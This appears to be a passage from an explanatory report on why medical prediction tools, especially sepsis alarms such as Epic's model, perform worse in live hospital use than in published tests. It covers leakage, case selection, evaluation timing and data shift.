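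Saidi and colleagues then compared their estimates of A with large studies published after the surveys they had used. For Alzheimer's disease, the estimate was 88% (95% interval 84% to 96%), and a study with 85,721 samples reported 91%. For schizophrenia, the estimate was 73% (70% to 81%), and a study of 1,100 people reported 80%. For autism, the estimate was 87% (80% to 93%), but a study of 1,026 people reported 75%, which is below the interval. They suggest that the autism model could still improve, but it is just as possible that the correction was too small. With only three comparisons, wide intervals and one miss, the evidence that publication and overfitting can explain the puzzle is stronger than the evidence that the method can reliably correct results in a particular field. The method also assumes that all the models in a field follow one learning curve.

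### Data leakage

Data leakage can also inflate a test score. It occurs when the training or test data contain information that the tool will not have in real use. A brain scan, for example, consists of many flat images called slices. Suppose a researcher has 100 slices from each of 60 people, shuffles all 6,000, and sets aside a fifth for testing. Practically everyone then has slices in both the training set and the test set. The model can learn to recognize each person's brain and recall the diagnosis, which raises its test score but does not help it diagnose a new patient. Pinto Neto and Pinho cite a critique in which this error inflated accuracy by about 26 percentage points. When the test kept each person's slices together, accuracy fell to about 67%.

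Another form of leakage, choosing measurements before setting aside the test patients, is particularly harmful in small samples. With 50 patients and thousands of measurements, some measurements will match the diagnosis by chance. If a researcher picks the best-matching ones using all the patients, those measurements will also match in the test patients, which inflates the reported accuracy. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a 2026 review, found that researchers often did this and that most of the studies had fewer than 100 participants. A single variable can also cause leakage, as when a model for predicting sepsis uses records of treatment that doctors began because they already suspected sepsis. Collecting data from more patients would not fix this problem or the leakage from shuffled slices.

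The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan keep a running count of affected papers in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. The latest version, from May 2024, lists 648 papers in 30 fields, compiled from 41 critical articles, up from 329 papers in 17 fields in an earlier count. The share of affected papers varies widely. One review of legal research found errors in 156 of 171 papers, and one in radiology found them in 16 of 62. The total depends on where critics have looked, and Kapoor and Narayanan suspect it is a vast underestimate, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*.

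An affected paper may still be right, but its main finding sometimes disappears after correction. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected four papers that had claimed complex models predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After the corrections, the complex models were not substantively better in any of the four.

### Predictions across five schizophrenia trials

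A research team can avoid leakage and still learn little about how well its model will perform elsewhere. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues analyzed data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with 99 to 481 usable patients each and 1,513 in all. They used 217 predictors, including symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and the assigned treatment, to predict which patients would be in remission after four weeks. Their main method was the elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of weak predictors to limit overfitting. They tested it in four ways.

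| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Tests above chance |
|---|---|---|
| On the patients who trained the model | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The pattern was the same with other definitions of improvement and with another type of model. Chekroud and colleagues concluded that such predictions depend heavily on context, but also considered that the trials might not have collected the right data. In Psychiatric News, Chekroud compared small prediction studies to phase 1 drug trials, the earliest tests in people, after which many promising drugs fail.

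Critics argued in a published reply that the models failed because they had too many predictors, not because outcomes depend on context. The data partly support this argument. The five trials had between 24 and 153 remissions each, so even the model with the most remissions had less than one per predictor. A traditional rule of thumb for ordinary regression is at least ten. The elastic net can manage with fewer, but with so few it will still learn a good deal of noise. Accuracy also fell by 12 points, most of the total loss, between the first test and the second, which used the same trials and so involved no change of context.

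Having too many predictors is a weaker explanation for the further fall from 0.60 to 0.54. The cross-validated models used the same 217 predictors and were also tested on patients they had not trained on, so the 0.60 already reflects much of the loss from overfitting. Differences between the trials may explain the rest, as may selection. Chekroud and colleagues tried 400 combinations of settings and reported the cross-validation score of the best one, which probably makes 0.60 slightly too high. Noise also matters, because in the smallest trial, with 24 remissions among 99 patients, the margin of error for balanced accuracy is more than 11 points.

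Chekroud and colleagues therefore showed that a model's good score within one trial was poor evidence of its accuracy in another, even a similar one, but not that context was the reason. The critics plausibly explain much of the failure, but not all of it. A more direct test would be to train models on the same five trials with a few predictors chosen in advance. If those models remained as accurate in the other trials, the critics would be right.

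Later work shows that some predictions of this kind do transfer. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025) predicted remission after three months in two other trials, one of 594 people with established schizophrenia and one of 323 people in a first episode of psychosis. The team, which included two people who had also worked on Chekroud's study, used 91 predictors and nested cross-validation. The model trained on the first trial had a balanced accuracy of 69.0% in that trial and 63.5% in the second. The model trained on the second trial had 62.4% in that trial and 65.7% in the first. A version with a handful of predictors reached 65.3% among 284 patients from the first trial whom the team had kept out of the main analysis.

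This supports the critics less than it may appear to, because the ratio of patients to predictors was hardly better than before. The larger of the two trials had about two remissions per predictor, much the same as Chekroud's pooled models, which failed. The number of predictors was also not the only change. Coutts and colleagues predicted a later outcome and included cognitive tests, one of which was among the strongest predictors of remission. The choice of outcome mattered too, since neither model worked in the other trial when they defined success as a 25% reduction in symptoms instead of remission.

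## How can the choice of cases and timing make a tool look better than it is?

Even a large, precise test can mislead if its patients are easier to classify than those on the ward, or if many of the predictions came too late to be useful. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On the same 77,582 hospital stays, its AUROC was 0.87 or 0.47, depending on which predictions the researchers counted.

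### The share of ill people in the sample

A tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 80% of ill people and does not flag 90% of healthy people. Laboratory samples often contain equal numbers of ill and healthy people, but in a clinic that sees 10,000 patients, only 2% might be ill.

| | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
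| Laboratory, half ill | 800 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 89% |
| Clinic, 2% ill | 160 of 200 | 980 of 9,800 | 14% |

Only the share of ill people differs between the laboratory and the clinic, as with the hospital alarm on a healthier ward. A flag multiplies the odds that a person is ill by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.80 / 0.10, or 8. The odds start at 1 to 1 in the laboratory and rise to 8 to 1, but in the clinic they start at 1 to 49 and rise only to 8 to 49. To keep a positive predictive value of 89% in the clinic, the tool would need a specificity of 99.8%, or no more than 20 false alarms among the 9,800 healthy patients.

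Overall accuracy hides the problem because it rises from 85% in the laboratory to about 90% in the clinic. A program that never flagged anyone would be correct for about 98% of the clinic's patients.

A half-and-half sample is fine if the researchers report sensitivity and specificity, because a clinic that knows its own rate of illness can use them to calculate the tool's predictive value there. But it is a mistake to quote the 89% as if it would hold in the clinic.

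### Leaving out difficult cases

The calculation assumes that the tool is as sensitive and specific in the clinic as it was in the laboratory. That is unlikely if the researchers left out unclear cases, because those are the ones a tool is most likely to get wrong, and a clinic can't turn such patients away. The researchers may have had a sensible reason for leaving them out, since nobody can mark a tool right or wrong on a patient whose diagnosis is in dispute.

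Suppose 50 of the clinic's 200 ill patients have an early or mild form of the disease, and the tool detects only half of them. Another 1,000 patients have a condition that resembles the disease, and the tool flags 400 of them. On everyone else it performs as it did in the laboratory. It now detects 145 ill patients instead of 160 and raises 1,280 false alarms instead of 980, so its positive predictive value falls from 14% to 10%.

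Adding easy cases makes a tool look better in the same way. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of the Epic model silently on 198,494 visits to the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.89 over all visits, but 68% of these were emergency department visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained wrist below someone with sepsis. Among the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency departments, 10% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.75. The AUROC also fell as urgency rose, from 0.95 among patients whom triage nurses had put in a low-priority group to 0.74 among those who needed immediate care.

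The 0.89 is a fair figure for an alarm that screens every patient, but a hospital that mainly wants help with its sicker patients should expect something closer to 0.75.

Excluding cases for technical reasons can also make a tool look better than it is. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. They made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at the four health systems studied. The share was highest at the University of Michigan, where a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught only about 42% of all cases. The exclusion is defensible because a warning could hardly have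 come in time for these patients, but a hospital that relies on the tool to screen for sepsis needs to know the lower figure.

### Targets chosen because the data had them

Researchers can test a tool only against recorded outcomes, which may differ from those doctors care about. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues examined ten papers from 2023 and 2024 on tools that read the free text in health records. In three of the papers, the developers had trained the model on an outcome that did not match the clinical goal, because it was the one their data contained.

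One team wanted to find cancer patients with undiagnosed depression. Its records showed only the depression that doctors had diagnosed, so patients whose doctors had missed it were labelled "no depression". Correctly flagging one of these patients would count as a false alarm, and a tool that repeated the doctors' oversights would score better. Another team wanted to pick the best treatment for lower back pain but had no record of whether any treatment had worked. Its model predicted where doctors had sent similar patients, although the paper's abstract described it as suggesting optimal treatments. A third team wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by the hospital's official priority rules. Relabelling the records would have taken too long, so the team trained its model on past decisions, which had not always followed those rules.

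All three teams acknowledged these problems in their papers. According to Kernahan and colleagues, the teams carried on because the data still served other aims, such as saving staff time or finding out whether doctors' notes improve a prediction. Ten papers are too few to show how common this practice is. A larger test set would not reveal the fault in the labels, because the test labels have the same fault as the training labels.

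Even experts who choose a target carefully can choose different ones. No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three standard definitions, which gave three different results that a vendor could honestly advertise. The AUROC was 0.94 for a definition based on Medicare's quality reporting, 0.89 for Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition, and 0.85 for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition.

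### Which predictions count

A sepsis alarm recalculates its score every 15 minutes or every hour, so a patient who stays three days may have hundreds of scores. An evaluator has to decide which scores to compare with the outcome. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Lichtner, 2026) compared three common ways to choose, using models trained on American intensive care records and tested on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin.

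Fixed-horizon scoring uses one score per patient, taken a set time before sepsis begins (here, six hours). Peak scoring uses each patient's highest score before sepsis begins. Continuous scoring uses every hourly score and counts a high score as correct only if sepsis follows within a set time (also six hours).

All three need an end point for patients who never develop sepsis. The evaluator can follow them until they leave or reach seven days. The other option, which Lichtner calls onset matching, is to pair each of them with a patient who did develop sepsis and stop counting after the same number of hours.

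| Method | AUROC in Berlin, unmatched | AUROC in Berlin, matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon | 0.61 | about the same |
| Peak score | about 0.67 | about 0.75 |
| Continuous | 0.67 | about the same |

The models and the hospital stays were the same throughout, yet the AUROC ranged from 0.61 to about 0.75. Peak scoring is sensitive to matching because a longer stay gives a patient more chances of a high score. If a patient without sepsis had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold each hour, and the hours were independent, the alarm would go off at least once in 21% of one-day stays and 62% of four-day stays. Real scores change slowly from hour to hour, so the effect is smaller but in the same direction. In Berlin, the patients without sepsis had longer records, which made them look riskier until Lichtner matched the lengths.

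Fixed-horizon scoring erred in the opposite direction on the American test data. Without matching, the evaluator scores patients who never had sepsis shortly before they leave intensive care, when most are recovering and easy to recognize as low-risk. Matching removed this advantage and lowered the AUROC by 0.14. A more basic weakness of the method is that nobody on a ward knows when a patient is six hours away from sepsis.

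Lichtner prefers continuous scoring without matching because it comes closest to showing what a nurse needs to know, which is whether an alarm means sepsis will soon follow. It also shows how many alarms staff would have to handle. At a sensitivity of 80%, the model would have raised 0.55 alarms an hour for each Berlin patient without sepsis, or about 13 a day. Silencing repeat alarms for four hours would cut this to about three a day.

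Judging a tool by each patient's highest score can also make it look much better than it is. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second Epic model silently during 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. They first used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or in the whole stay for patients without it, and found an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, the average AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

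Many of the patients without sepsis came only for a short emergency visit. Half of them left within 4.7 hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm. The peak method also ignored false alarms that sounded in sepsis patients more than eight hours before onset. Bias may not explain the whole difference, though. The hourly test began two hours after admission and compared patients at the same point in their stay, which is harder than identifying who will develop sepsis at some point.

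When Tuttle and colleagues silenced repeat alerts for eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. They suspect that early false alarms had silenced later alerts that mattered.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model was a form of logistic regression, developed on 405,000 patient encounters, that scored each patient from 0 to 100. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

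In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the tool on 38,455 hospitalizations at their medical center and found an AUROC of 0.63. They set the alarm to sound at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended. It sounded for 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%, and only about 12% of those involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%.

The sample was large on both sides, so chance cannot explain the gap. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed it to Epic's choice of target and timing. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the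 time they recognized it. MedCity News (2021) described the model more bluntly as "essentially trained to identify which patients will be billed for sepsis". Singh criticized Epic's definition as imprecise and of little clinical use, but did not accuse the company of a mistake in its analysis.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings, saying the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. Epic said the researchers' threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would have produced fewer false alarms for ward staff. It also said that in live use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Epic cited a preprint from the University of Colorado's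 health system, where the model had been more accurate than the existing warning score.

The argument about the threshold is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed, and the AUROC would still have been 0.63. The 183 patients who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time are a better argument. Finding them would have taken 6,971 alerts, or about 38 for each patient. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long staff need to check an alert and how much patients gain from earlier treatment, and the Michigan test did not measure either.

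### Predictions made before treatment

The 2021 test counted scores up to when a patient met the criteria for sepsis. By then, a doctor may already have started treatment. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 hospitalizations at the same Michigan hospital from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They tested the first Epic model with three cut-off times, using each patient's highest score up to each cut-off.

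| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

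In a typical case, a doctor notices that a patient looks unwell, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the electronic record, and the patient's score rises because the Epic model used antibiotics as an input. When the patient meets the formal criteria an hour later, a conventional test counts the higher score as an early warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. When Kamran and colleagues discarded every score that came after such an order, the model ranked patients no better than chance. They also point out that another team had found no improvement in the time to antibiotics when a hospital used the model.

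The orders explain only part of the fall. Scores from before treatment are also based on less data, because they come earlier. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 on meeting the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar data, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but it suggests that much of the Epic model's loss came from having to predict earlier, and the rest from having less information about what the doctors were doing.

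An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, and peak scoring may be the reason. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about five hours into their stay, so their peak came from only a few scores. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours, and those who never had one of the four orders could have had far more scores. If the stays had been equally long, the AUROC might have been a little above 0.5.

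The AUROC was still only 0.55 when Kamran and colleagues used a looser cut-off, discarding only the scores that came after an order for antibiotics or fluids. This cut-off is arguably fairer to the tool because it keeps scores that came after a lactate order but before treatment was ordered. Lactate was the first order in 47% of sepsis cases, and a doctor who orders it may still be undecided, so an alert at that point could speed up the antibiotics.

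### The second version

These results describe a model that Epic has since replaced. The company told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan test was published, and released it in August 2022. The new version uses decision trees instead of regression and is trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3 instead of by billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own records. Epic told Wong and colleagues that three years later, in August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

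Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the independent results agreed, ranging from 0.82 in Michigan to 0.92 in Cleveland. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. When the team counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the second version still scored 0.80 to 0.90. Its warning typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that order.

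When Dutta and colleagues stopped counting at the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not change. Stopping at the first lactate order reduced it from 0.89 to 0.75 but improved precision. Both changes would make sense if this analysis had mostly compared patients ill enough to need a lactate test, who are harder to tell apart.

Unlike the first version, the second can therefore rank patients well even before their doctors act. It still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases that Wong and colleagues counted, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues' result of 0.62 near Boston came from the version without local retraining. Hospitals that skip this step may therefore also get poorer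 results, although the study's hour-by-hour method probably lowered the figure too.

The Sepsis-3 target still depends partly on what doctors do, because researchers identify an infection by looking for a culture and antibiotics. Staff at the four health systems could see the alerts, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order both could have made itself more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived. The silent tests avoid this problem. But in all these studies, a patient whose sepsis no doctor treated counts as a patient without sepsis, so a correct alert for that patient would be recorded as a false alarm.

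## How much does accuracy fall on live data, and why?

Prediction models usually lose some accuracy on new patients, typically about 0.03 of AUROC. Four studies that followed models onto live data found falls of 0.01 to 0.08. The causes are differences between patients, changes over time, and differences between the stored records and the live feed. Predicted risks can become badly wrong even when AUROC falls only slightly.

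### The usual size of the drop

Researchers often cite the finding by Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *External validations of cardiovascular clinical prediction models*, that more than 80% of external validations show lower accuracy, with a median fall of 11%. The team searched for external validations of 1,382 models published between 1990 and early 2015 that predict heart disease, stroke and related outcomes, and found none for 58% of them. For the rest, they compared the AUROC in each validation with the one the developers had reported.

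The 11% is a share of the AUROC above 0.5, because a model that guesses already scores 0.5:

change = (validation AUROC − development AUROC) / (development AUROC − 0.5)

The median model had a development AUROC of 0.77, which is 0.27 above the 0.5 expected by chance. The 11% fall applies to that 0.27, so the AUROC drops by about 0.03, to 0.74. Taking 11% off the full 0.77 would give about 0.69 and greatly overstate the loss.

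The 81% figure is probably too high. The same article reports a gain of 2.7% or more for a quarter of the validations, which is impossible if only 19% held steady or improved. It also counts 795 validations that fell and 352 that did not, which would make the share 69%. The 81% seems to include validations that had no development AUROC to compare with. The median fall of 11% is consistent with the 69% figure.

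Individual results varied widely, with the middle half of the changes running from a loss of 32% to a gain of 2.7%. Researchers tested one model of heart surgery risk 94 times, and its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.90. Chance explains some of this spread, since the median validation included only 68 patients who had the outcome.

*Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer*, a 2019 review, found a median fall of 0.029 in the c statistic, the equivalent of AUROC for survival times. Most of the validations it covered appeared in the same article as the model, which tends to make the fall smaller. In the heart disease review, the fall was about 10 percentage points smaller in validations that developers published alongside their own model than in independent ones.

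These figures are only a rough guide to live use, because most of the validations used previously collected data and most of the models were older statistical ones. Some of the loss also comes from overfitting, since many developers had reported the AUROC for the same patients whose data they used to train the model.

### Different patients

*DEPLOYR* distinguishes three forms of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, as when a hospital moves an alarm from general wards to a ward for elderly patients. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common. In concept shift, the same inputs come to predict a different outcome. For example, a shop's customers buy gifts in December, so a model trained on those purchases would misjudge what they want for themselves in January.

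Only concept shift makes a previously correct model wrong. But even a correct model's AUROC can fall if the new patients are more alike.

Accuracy drops more when the new patients differ more from the original ones. Wessler and colleagues had clinicians compare the two groups in each validation by recruitment setting, eligibility, treatment, time period and length of follow-up. The median loss was 3.7% for closely related groups, 9.0% for related ones and 17.2% for distantly related ones. Starting from 0.77, these are falls of about 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05.

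Some of the same researchers later measured how much of the drop in AUROC comes from a narrower range of patients. In *Generalizability of cardiovascular disease clinical prediction models* (2022), Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues tested 104 models on patients from clinical trials. They calculated what each model's AUROC would be if its predicted risks for these patients were exactly right. If every patient had a risk of 10%, for example, even a perfect model would score 0.5. The fall from the development AUROC to this hypothetical one is due to the range of patients, and any further fall is due to errors in the model.

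The median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, losing about half of its margin over chance (0.5). Roughly half of that loss came from the narrower range of patients and half from errors in the model. Among the more similar pairs of groups, the loss was 30%, and about two-thirds of it came from the range of patients. Trials select patients by strict criteria, so a hospital that admits a wider range of patients would probably see a smaller drop.

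The distinction matters to a hospital because retraining can correct a model's errors but cannot make similar patients easier to rank. The errors were serious enough that, for 91% of the models, doctors using some plausible treatment threshold would have done better to treat everyone or no one. Adjusting the predictions to the local rate of illness greatly reduced this risk.

### Stored records and the live feed

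A live program may receive different data from what researchers later find in the archive, even for the same patients in the same week. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) call this infrastructure shift and distinguish it from temporal shift, the effect of changes in patients and care from one year to the next. Their model predicts which patients at the University of Michigan's hospital will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. They trained it on admissions from 2013 to 2017 and then evaluated it three times.

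1. They ran the model on archived records from July 2019 to June 2020. The AUROC was 0.778.
2. They ran it silently on the live feed from July 2020 to June 2021. The AUROC was 0.767.
3. They later extracted the records of the second year's patients from the archive and ran the model again. The AUROC was 0.783.

The second and third scores are for the same patients, so they differ because of the data source. The first and third use the same source, so they differ because of time.

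total drop = 0.778 − 0.767 = 0.011

temporal shift = 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005

infrastructure shift = 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016

The ranking improved slightly over time, so the live feed accounted for the whole drop. The differences are small, though, and neither the total drop (95% interval −0.033 to 0.056) nor the effect of the live feed was statistically significant. The second year fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, which the team thinks made these infections easier to predict. In an ordinary year, the ranking might have worsened somewhat over time.

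The model's Brier score did worsen over time. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened, so lower is better. It rose from 0.163 to 0.186 between the two years of archived records, and was only slightly higher, at 0.189, on the live feed. The model still ranked patients about as well as before, but its risk estimates had become less accurate, almost entirely because of temporal shift.

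Ötles and colleagues then looked for the inputs responsible. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the two sources at least once, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient days. They replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the archived values, using data from the first half of the live year. The AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.787 when they replaced the data on medicines from earlier hospital stays, and from 0.769 to 0.774 when they replaced the data on medicines from the current stay. Replacing most other groups made little difference.

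Engineers could repair some of the discrepancies, such as ward codes that the two systems processed differently. Others came from how hospitals keep records. Doctors change the start and end dates of prescriptions, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal may appear up to a day after the result. The team therefore replaced medication orders, which doctors often cancel, with records of the doses patients had received. The live feed also failed on 10 of 356 days, which explains most of the few large differences between live and archived scores.

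At University College London Hospitals, late record-keeping changed which forecasting method looked best. In *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of forecasting how many patients would need an intensive care bed after planned surgery. The hospital's existing method counted the beds that staff had requested in the electronic record. The second method was a model with 31 routine inputs, such as age, blood tests and the planned length of the operation. The third was a larger model that also used booking forms and notes from the assessment before surgery.

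The team developed and tested the models on 38,656 past operations, then ran them silently for three weeks in 2024. The table gives the typical error in beds per day (the root mean square error) for forecasts made one day before surgery.

| | Site A, stored | Site A, live | Site B, stored | Site B, live | Site C, stored | Site C, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed requests | 0.96 | 1.64 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 1.16 |
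| Smaller model | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.01 | 1.46 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Larger model | 0.98 | 1.37 | 1.01 | 1.62 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

On stored data, the bed requests were the most accurate method at all three sites, so those results would have given the hospital no reason to adopt either model. On live data, the smaller model was the most accurate at sites A and C, which together handle 72% of the operations, while the bed requests remained the most accurate at site B.

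The booking and assessment fields were 85% to 95% complete in the stored records but only 45% to 55% complete live, because staff often filled them in later. Both the larger model and the existing method therefore looked better on the stored data than they would in live use. The routine inputs were about as complete live as in storage. AUROC would not have shown the change in ranking, because it fell to 0.88 for both models, from 0.91 for the smaller and 0.92 for the larger.

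The live run covered only 710 operations and 81 intensive care admissions, too few for the team to calculate margins of error for the bed forecasts. The ranking of the two models at any one site could be due to chance. The gap in completeness is too large to be due to chance, and it is a good reason to expect the larger model to do worse live.

### Change over time

A model can also start well and decline. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in routine use at a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds. The table compares their results in the test before deployment, the first six months of use, and the period after that.

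| System | AUROC: before, first six months, later | Calibration slope: before, first six months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: 30-day risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 means that differences in predicted risk match the real ones, and a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71, if two patients' predicted odds differ tenfold, their actual odds differ only about fivefold. In the first six months, the AUROC of systems A and B fell by only 0.01, but their slopes had already fallen to 0.88 and 0.86. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed that a fixed alarm threshold no longer corresponded to the same level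 of risk.

Kopanitsa found that calibration worsened most when more inputs were missing. In three of the four systems, it also worsened clearly when data arrived late. The gaps in the acute care systems were mainly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. Changes in patients' demographics had little or no association with the decline. These results fit the London and Michigan findings, but they are correlations from four anonymous systems at one organization.

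Staff could also see these systems' output, and any predicted events that staff prevented would have lowered the slope. Only Systems A and B prompted staff to act on urgent cases, and their slopes fell furthest. Some of the apparent decline may therefore have occurred because the alerts worked.

Silent runs avoid this problem, and one found a larger drop in a system that reads text. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches cancer patients' notes for six side effects of immunotherapy. The agent runs GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, in several steps that detect a side effect, grade its severity, and record whether the doctor blamed the drug and how certain the doctor was. The team tested it on 263 stored notes, then ran it silently on 884 new ones from May to July 2025.

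The headline F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.92 on stored notes to between 0.72 and 0.79 on live ones. These figures are not quite comparable, because the 0.92 is for detecting current side effects only, while the live scores also pool the labels for cause and certainty. The separate scores for those two labels are more closely comparable. Cause fell from 0.92 or higher to 0.77, and certainty from at least 0.93 to 0.80, so the drop was still around 0.15.

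Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop in F1 to new note templates, a wider range of patients and different writing habits. They had refined the agent's instructions on only 26 notes, all from patients with one of the six side effects. But F1, like positive predictive value, falls when cases become rarer. Suppose a system detects 90% of the notes that describe a side effect and wrongly flags 3% of the others. Its F1 would be 0.91 if 30% of the notes described a side effect, and 0.73 if only 5% did. If side effects were rarer in the live notes, some of the drop would have occurred even if the agent read notes as well as before. Errors in the human labels may also have contributed, since one research assistant labelled most of the live notes alone.

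### Small and large drops

The silent run of twelve models at Stanford is useful for comparing drops in accuracy because the models were all of the same type and were tested at the same hospital over the same period. When a doctor orders a blood test, each model predicts whether one result will be abnormal, so that doctors can skip uninformative tests. *DEPLOYR* tested the models on orders from 2015 to 2021 and then on live orders during five weeks in early 2023.

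All twelve models scored lower on live data. AUROC fell by between 0.01 (calcium) and 0.08 (sodium), with a median fall of 0.05. The four models with a stored AUROC of 0.85 or more lost between 8% and 14% of their AUROC above 0.5, and the three at 0.70 or below lost between 25% and 41%. The pattern is loose, because the calcium and sodium models had the smallest and largest falls despite starting at almost the same level. The team suggests three causes: changes in the data, inputs that were not available at the time of the order, and errors in matching archive fields to live ones. It did not separate these causes, which the Michigan method could have done.

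The next table puts the AUROC results on the scale that Wessler and colleagues used.

| Evaluation | Share of AUROC above 0.5 lost |
|---|---|
| Michigan, bowel infection | 4% |
| London, smaller model | 7% |
| London, larger model | 10% |
| Stanford, twelve models | 3% to 41%, median 14% |
| Kopanitsa's four systems, first six months | 3% to 8% |
| Kopanitsa's four systems, later | 6% to 19% |

Most of these losses are close to the median of 11% for external validations, even though those usually involved a different group of patients. A hospital that tests a model on its own recent records and then uses it on its own wards avoids much of the change in patients, but the live data feed and the passage of time can cancel that advantage.

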